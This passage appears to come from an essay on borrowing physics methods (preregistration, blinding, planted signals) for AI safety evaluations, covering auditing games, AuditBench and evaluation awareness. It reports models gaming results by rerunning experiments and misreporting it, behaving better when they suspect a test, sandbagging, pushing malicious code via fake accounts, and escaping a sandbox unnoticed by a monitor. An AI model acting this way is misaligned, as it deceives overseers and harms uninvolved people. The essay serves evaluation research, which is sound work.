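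The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut parts of it, but it cut nothing, and METR made only minor changes that did not affect its conclusions. The published criticism suggests that the right to veto did not silence the reviewers, though the public would not have known about a review that Anthropic had blocked.

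An outside review of this kind is much better than none, but it is more like the review of an ordinary article than of a Registered Report. The reviewers saw Anthropic's conclusion and evidence together. They had no earlier document stating what evidence would have led Anthropic to the opposite conclusion, so they had to judge for themselves whether it had changed its criteria to fit the results.

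In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, expecting the company to revise the public version. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix explaining the differences, so readers can see what changed after the two organisations talked.

### Secrecy, speed and models that change

Confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to check a plan against the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access to internal data but then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and disclose that evidence had been redacted.

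METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Preregistration is useful here because the two sides could agree privately beforehand on how to interpret each possible result. An evaluator that holds a sealed plan can confirm that the company followed it without revealing the contents, much as people outside the Muon g−2 collaboration kept its clock setting secret. McCaslin and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for hazardous details, with a government institute vouching for them in the company's report.

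Lack of time is a harder problem. McCaslin and colleagues cite past releases in which safety teams had only hours or days to consider the results. Vaccaro and colleagues say that a large uplift trial can take months, while models advance from week to week. They propose using earlier trials to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and running a new trial only as a spot check or when the prediction is worrying. That prediction would rest on few trials and could fail for a model that improves in a way the benchmarks do not measure.

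Carro and colleagues concede that their procedure does not suit very short timelines or routine evaluations with settled methods. For routine tests, though, a company could register one plan and apply it to every new model, which would add almost no work per release and make any change to the tests visible. People who probe a new model for unknown dangers cannot say in advance what they will find, so requiring them to report only planned findings would be harmful. They can label unplanned findings as exploratory and register a follow-up test to measure how common the behaviour is.

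A preregistered plan may also describe a model that is no longer available, because companies update and retire the models they offer online, sometimes without changing the name. Gringras had to discard 2,000 responses to his sycophancy questions because they came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro, which left him with no usable sycophancy data for one of his six models. Vaccaro's template calls for the exact model version and the date of access, so readers can tell if a later team tested a different one. To repeat the original test, that team needs the original model. Researchers can keep a copy if the developer has published the model's files, but otherwise they depend on the company to preserve it.

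## Blinding and planted signals in tests of AI systems

Even with a registered plan, AI evaluators can watch the scores arrive and bias their analysis towards the result they want. Physicists hide the result to prevent this, and a few LIGO physicists planted fake signals to test whether their colleagues would recognise a real one. Both methods have partial counterparts in AI evaluation, but evaluators face an added difficulty because an AI model, unlike a muon, may behave differently when it is being measured.

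### Hiding scores from the evaluators

Blinded scoring is the easiest technique to copy. People or other AI models often judge whether an answer was harmful or dishonest, and they may score it more leniently if they know it came from the model a company wants to release. Gringras used a program to remove identifying details before scoring, which takes almost no effort. A judge who works with a model every day may still recognise its style.

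Blinding the judges protects only the marking from bias. Evaluators also decide which faulty runs to discard, how to count refusals and when to stop looking for bugs, and they could hide the total score from themselves while they decide, as KTeV did with its result. Suppose a company will accept a score of up to 60% on a dangerous task, the model scored 63%, and a program subtracts a number the analysts don't know, in this case 12 points. The analysts see 51%. If discarding some faulty runs lowers the score by four points, they see it fall to 47%, but they don't know that the true score has fallen to 59% and the model now passes. They would also have to avoid reading most of the answers, because anyone who reads enough of them can estimate the true score.

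The limit of 60% matters as much as the score. Physicists fix their cuts before they see the blinded results, and the limit here could likewise be set by people who cannot see the results. Developers usually apply their own limits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5.1 concludes, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but that it cannot replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. This may well be right, but people who are about to release a model are badly placed to settle an uncertain question about it.

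No single score shows whether a model can replace an expert, so a fixed limit would not be enough. An outside panel could instead read anonymous files of evidence, one on the new model and several on older models whose abilities researchers already understand, and decide which models cross the threshold before learning their names. Nobody appears to have tried this.

### Hiding the answer from the model

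A test of whether a model can discover something works only if the model does not already know it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test by the research group Epoch AI. The models had to invent a better way of training AI systems. Epoch compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The first two models had never seen the paper on that method. Each got 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access.

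Neither model came close to matching the human method. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced no improvement. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gains on a generous assessment, but its method made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared scores at equal running times and counted only work within the rules. The drop comes largely from how the scorer treats a slow method, so evaluators should settle that rule before they see a score.

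Both models also behaved like motivated analysts, repeating nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually give a better number. Their reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model partway through training). Even if a method does nothing, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Evaluators who let an AI model analyse results therefore have a reason to hide the score from the model too.

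Epoch's blinding did not last, because newer models came out before it had finished the write-up, and their training data probably included the human paper. The best of them, GPT-6 Astra, based its method on a partial copy of the published one without saying so, although it had searched the starting code for the published method's name. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the published method and gave up after several failed experiments.

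These later scores are weak evidence about the models' ability to invent, but they are still useful because knowing the answer should only have helped, and the newer models still fell short of the human result. So did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the paper. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out an idea is a bottleneck, as well as coming up with one.

Fermilab could keep its clock locked up for years, but a published method stays hidden from AI models only until somebody trains a new one. Evaluators can use unpublished research instead, but they need a fresh supply each time and someone to judge the work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most tests of AI research ability use narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify, and a program can mark those without bias. For an open question, the natural judges are the people who did the original research, but they know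 which answer they reached.

### When the model suspects a test

Epoch could keep its answer secret for a while, but it is harder to hide that a test is taking place. Clever Hans read cues from the people around him, and an AI model can find cues in the wording of a task or in suspiciously tidy files. A model has evaluation awareness when its behaviour or reasoning shows that it recognises someone is probably testing it.

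*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers tests of models before their release. In one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts. OpenAI found that its agents write much less reasoning once they know a program is monitoring them.

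If safe models pass a test 95% of the time and dangerous ones 10%, a pass multiplies the odds of safety by 9.5. Now suppose a dangerous model recognises the test and behaves well in a share $h$ of cases. It passes with probability $h + 0.1(1-h)$, and the value of a pass falls quickly:

| Share of tests in which a dangerous model hides its behaviour | Factor by which a pass multiplies the odds of safety |
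|---|---|
| 0% | 9.5 |
| 10% | 5.0 |
| 43% | 2.0 |
| 96% | 1.0 |

In the last row, a pass provides no evidence. But the 96% from the institute's test does not measure $h$, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and decide that it is not, or decide that it is and behave as it would anyway. The relevant figure is how often the suspicion changes what the model does, and there is much less evidence about that.

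Anthropic has a measure that comes closer. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states examines transcripts of tests, and a judge decides whether the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts met this standard, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The third row of the table uses the 43% figure and assumes the worst case, in which every one of those choices hid a misdeed. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction. Anthropic did list as a limitation of its August risk report that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

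One way to check whether a model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested is to tell it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2, the general-release version of Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%.

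peralice did this in a couple of days, on one task, and calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, good behaviour in an obvious test tells us much less about Fable 5.2 than about Fable 5.1. The experiment may even understate the effect, because Fable 5.2 could already have suspected a test in some of the runs without the extra line. The method is simple, though peralice found it expensive to run, and a developer could repeat it on its most important safety tests.

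In July 2026, during one of the UK institute's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models knowing they were being tested. Good test scores alone cannot settle this, since either could produce them.

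When a model suspects it is being tested, its bad behaviour keeps more of its value as evidence than its good behaviour does. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said this would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasons that the situation is simulated, since a model that wrongly decides it is in a simulation can do real damage.

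LIGO's physicists had to take every candidate seriously because any of them might be real. An ideal AI model would do the same with every task, and Anthropic, in the published principles that cheema quotes, asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Evaluators can work with a model that recognises tests, as long as this does not change its behaviour. peralice's comparison is a first step towards measuring whether it does.

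### Planted flaws

The closest thing to a blind injection in AI research is an auditing game, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a game in which several teams found a planted objective. The successful teams relied heavily on samples of the model's training data, and the team without access to that data failed.

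That game contained no unaltered model, so a team could not raise a false alarm about a harmless one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models. Sandbagging means that a model hides how capable it is, which would defeat a test for dangerous abilities. One team prepared five models, two that deliberately did badly on some tests and three that were harmless but could have odd habits, such as frequent use of double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers. To win, it had to give every sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every harmless model no more than 50%, and support its accusations with evidence that a referee found readable.

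The auditors classified one of the five models correctly. They caught one sandbagger, missed the other and labelled all three harmless models as sandbaggers. In a second round, with 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models further, they classified two correctly. Labelling every model a sandbagger would also have given two correct answers, and labelling every model harmless would have given three.

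Taylor and colleagues say that one team and ten models, counting five from an easier practice game, are too few to estimate detection rates. But the game did expose a fault in the auditors' methods, as a single injection can. The auditors had relied too much on reading transcripts, and they mistook odd but harmless behavior for evidence against a model. Without the three harmless models, they would have seemed to do respectably in the first round, catching one model out of two.

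Afterwards, Taylor and colleagues tried other techniques on the same models, and some looked promising. They warn that these results are weak evidence that the auditors could have won, because by then everyone knew the answers. LIGO's analysts had the same problem with the injection they missed during the Sumatran earthquakes.

### What AuditBench measures

Human auditors are hard to find, and they can't audit the same model blind again once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI investigator, which can start afresh each time. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, are obvious, while others, such as a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, appear only in certain conversations. The models rarely disclose their hidden behaviours when asked.

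The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of attempts when it could only hold ordinary conversations, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second AI model to write many fragments of text for the target model to continue.

Some tools made the investigator perform worse. When it received summaries of another program's audit, its success rate fell to 30.9%, partly because it followed that program's hypotheses instead of exploring on its own. On models that withhold information to protect animals, it found the behaviour in 37 of 64 attempts with the summaries and 60 of 64 without them. Researchers could hardly have discovered this without planting the behaviours themselves, and AuditBench is best suited to such comparisons.

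It falls well short of a blind injection, though, for anyone who wants to know how far to trust a real audit:

| | LIGO's 2010 exercise | AuditBench |
|---|---|---|
| Did the searchers know something was there? | No | Yes, the instructions said so |
| Could there have been nothing to find? | Yes | No, all 56 models had a behaviour |
| What counted as success? | One agreed verdict | One correct guess out of as many as ten |
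| What followed from the finding? | A discovery paper and a vote | Nothing |

Allowing ten guesses is less generous than it may seem, because the investigator did not have the list of 14 behaviours, from which ten random picks would succeed 71% of the time. The lack of unaltered models is a more serious problem. The instructions mention an optional ordinary model, but only as a labelled reference. They also encourage the investigator to finish with close to the maximum number of suspicions if the evidence allows. It would probably have listed suspicions about an unaltered model too, and a suspicion it raises about every model is no evidence that a particular one was altered.

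The researchers also refined their tools on 12 of the 56 models, covering six of the behaviours, and the published results appear to include those models. This is like keeping a tuning sample in the final result, and it may make the better tools look slightly more effective than they are.

### A programme modelled on LIGO's

A stronger test would run the exercise on an organisation's real safety review, from the first tests to the decision on whether to release a model. Somebody other than the developer and the reviewers, such as a government institute, would have to decide at random whether to plant a behaviour in a copy of the model, choose which one, and keep a sealed record of what it had done. A developer that made these choices itself would be tempted to pick flaws that its reviewers were good at finding.

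Many of the copies should be unaltered, and the reviewers should not know how many. The auditors in the sandbagging game spent about 32 hours on each model in the first round. At that pace, ten altered and ten unaltered models would take one person 640 hours, or 16 weeks of work. If the reviewers judged all 20 correctly, the odds that a model they flagged had a planted flaw would be nearly three times higher than before they flagged it, even on pessimistic assumptions.

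Unlike shifted LIGO data, which should contain no real signals, an unaltered AI model may have flaws of its own, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their investigator may have found some. A committee would have to investigate each accusation and decide whether it was sound. It should do this before it learns which copies were unaltered, or it will be too quick to dismiss a real flaw as a false alarm.

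Before anyone opens the envelope, the review should produce a complete risk report and a signed decision to release the model or hold it back, just as the Big Dog exercise produced a finished paper and a vote. A company might find that its auditors noticed the planted flaw but its managers explained it away, which no benchmark of auditing tools would reveal. An exercise this long could happen only a few times a year, so it would expose faults in the procedure without measuring a success rate. Frequent automated tests like AuditBench could measure success rates, much as projected images do for airport screeners between covert tests.

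The institute should also announce each exercise when it seals the envelope, and publish the outcome, whatever it is. Otherwise companies will publicize only the flaws their reviewers caught.

### Unknown dangers, closed doors and false alarms

The most serious objection is that nobody knows what to plant. LIGO could use Einstein's equations to predict what two merging black holes would look like in its data, but no comparable theory predicts what a dangerous AI model would look like. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, because the training that creates them changes only a small part of the model. They may also be harder to find, since Taylor and colleagues note that a model trained directly to underperform need not reason about doing so, and its written reasoning may therefore not reveal the underperformance.

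In AuditBench, the investigator's success depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, although both types had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in their training methods. Nobody knows which type a naturally flawed model would resemble, so neither figure can be taken as the chance that an audit would catch a real danger.

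A high score on planted flaws is therefore only limited reassurance. A low score is more informative, because if reviewers miss crude flaws, or accuse harmless models as readily as altered ones, their clean report on a real model means little, whatever real dangers look like. Organisers can also ask several outside groups to plant flaws by different methods, so that the result depends less on one group's idea of a dangerous model.

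Developers also control access to their models, and outsiders cannot plant anything in a model they do not have. AuditBench and the sandbagging game therefore both used Meta's Llama 3.3, which anyone can download but is much weaker than today's best models. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that independent evaluators work inside a company and test its safety claims. Their first pilot is with OpenAI. One claim they would test is that the company's monitoring software would notice an AI agent operating inside the company without permission.

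Planted signals are well suited to testing that claim. Testers could add fake misconduct to the agents' ordinary activity, most of which is presumably harmless, and count both false alarms and misses, as airports do. The UK institute has tried something similar in simulation. According to 凤凰网, it had models try to break out of a sealed computing environment while a monitor checked their actions. In the weakest environment, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. Evaluators inside a company would still be there by invitation, but their contract could oblige the company to publish how many exercises it started and how each ended.

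A false alarm could cost a company a great deal of money if it led the company to hold back a harmless model. That gives the company more reason to find out how often its reviewers raise false alarms. In an exercise, a false alarm takes up only the reviewers' time, because the organizers reveal the answer before anyone acts on the verdict. If the auditors in the sandbagging exercise had been advising a company, it might have held back three harmless models.

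Mistaking a real alarm for an exercise would be worse. Big Dog's analysts suspected throughout that their signal was planted, but a gravitational wave does no harm while physicists study it, whereas an AI agent attacking a company's computers might do damage while reviewers deliberate. Somebody who knows which alarms are planted therefore has to be on call at all hours and tell reviewers immediately, when they ask, whether an alarm is real, even though asking would spoil the exercise, which is a small loss.
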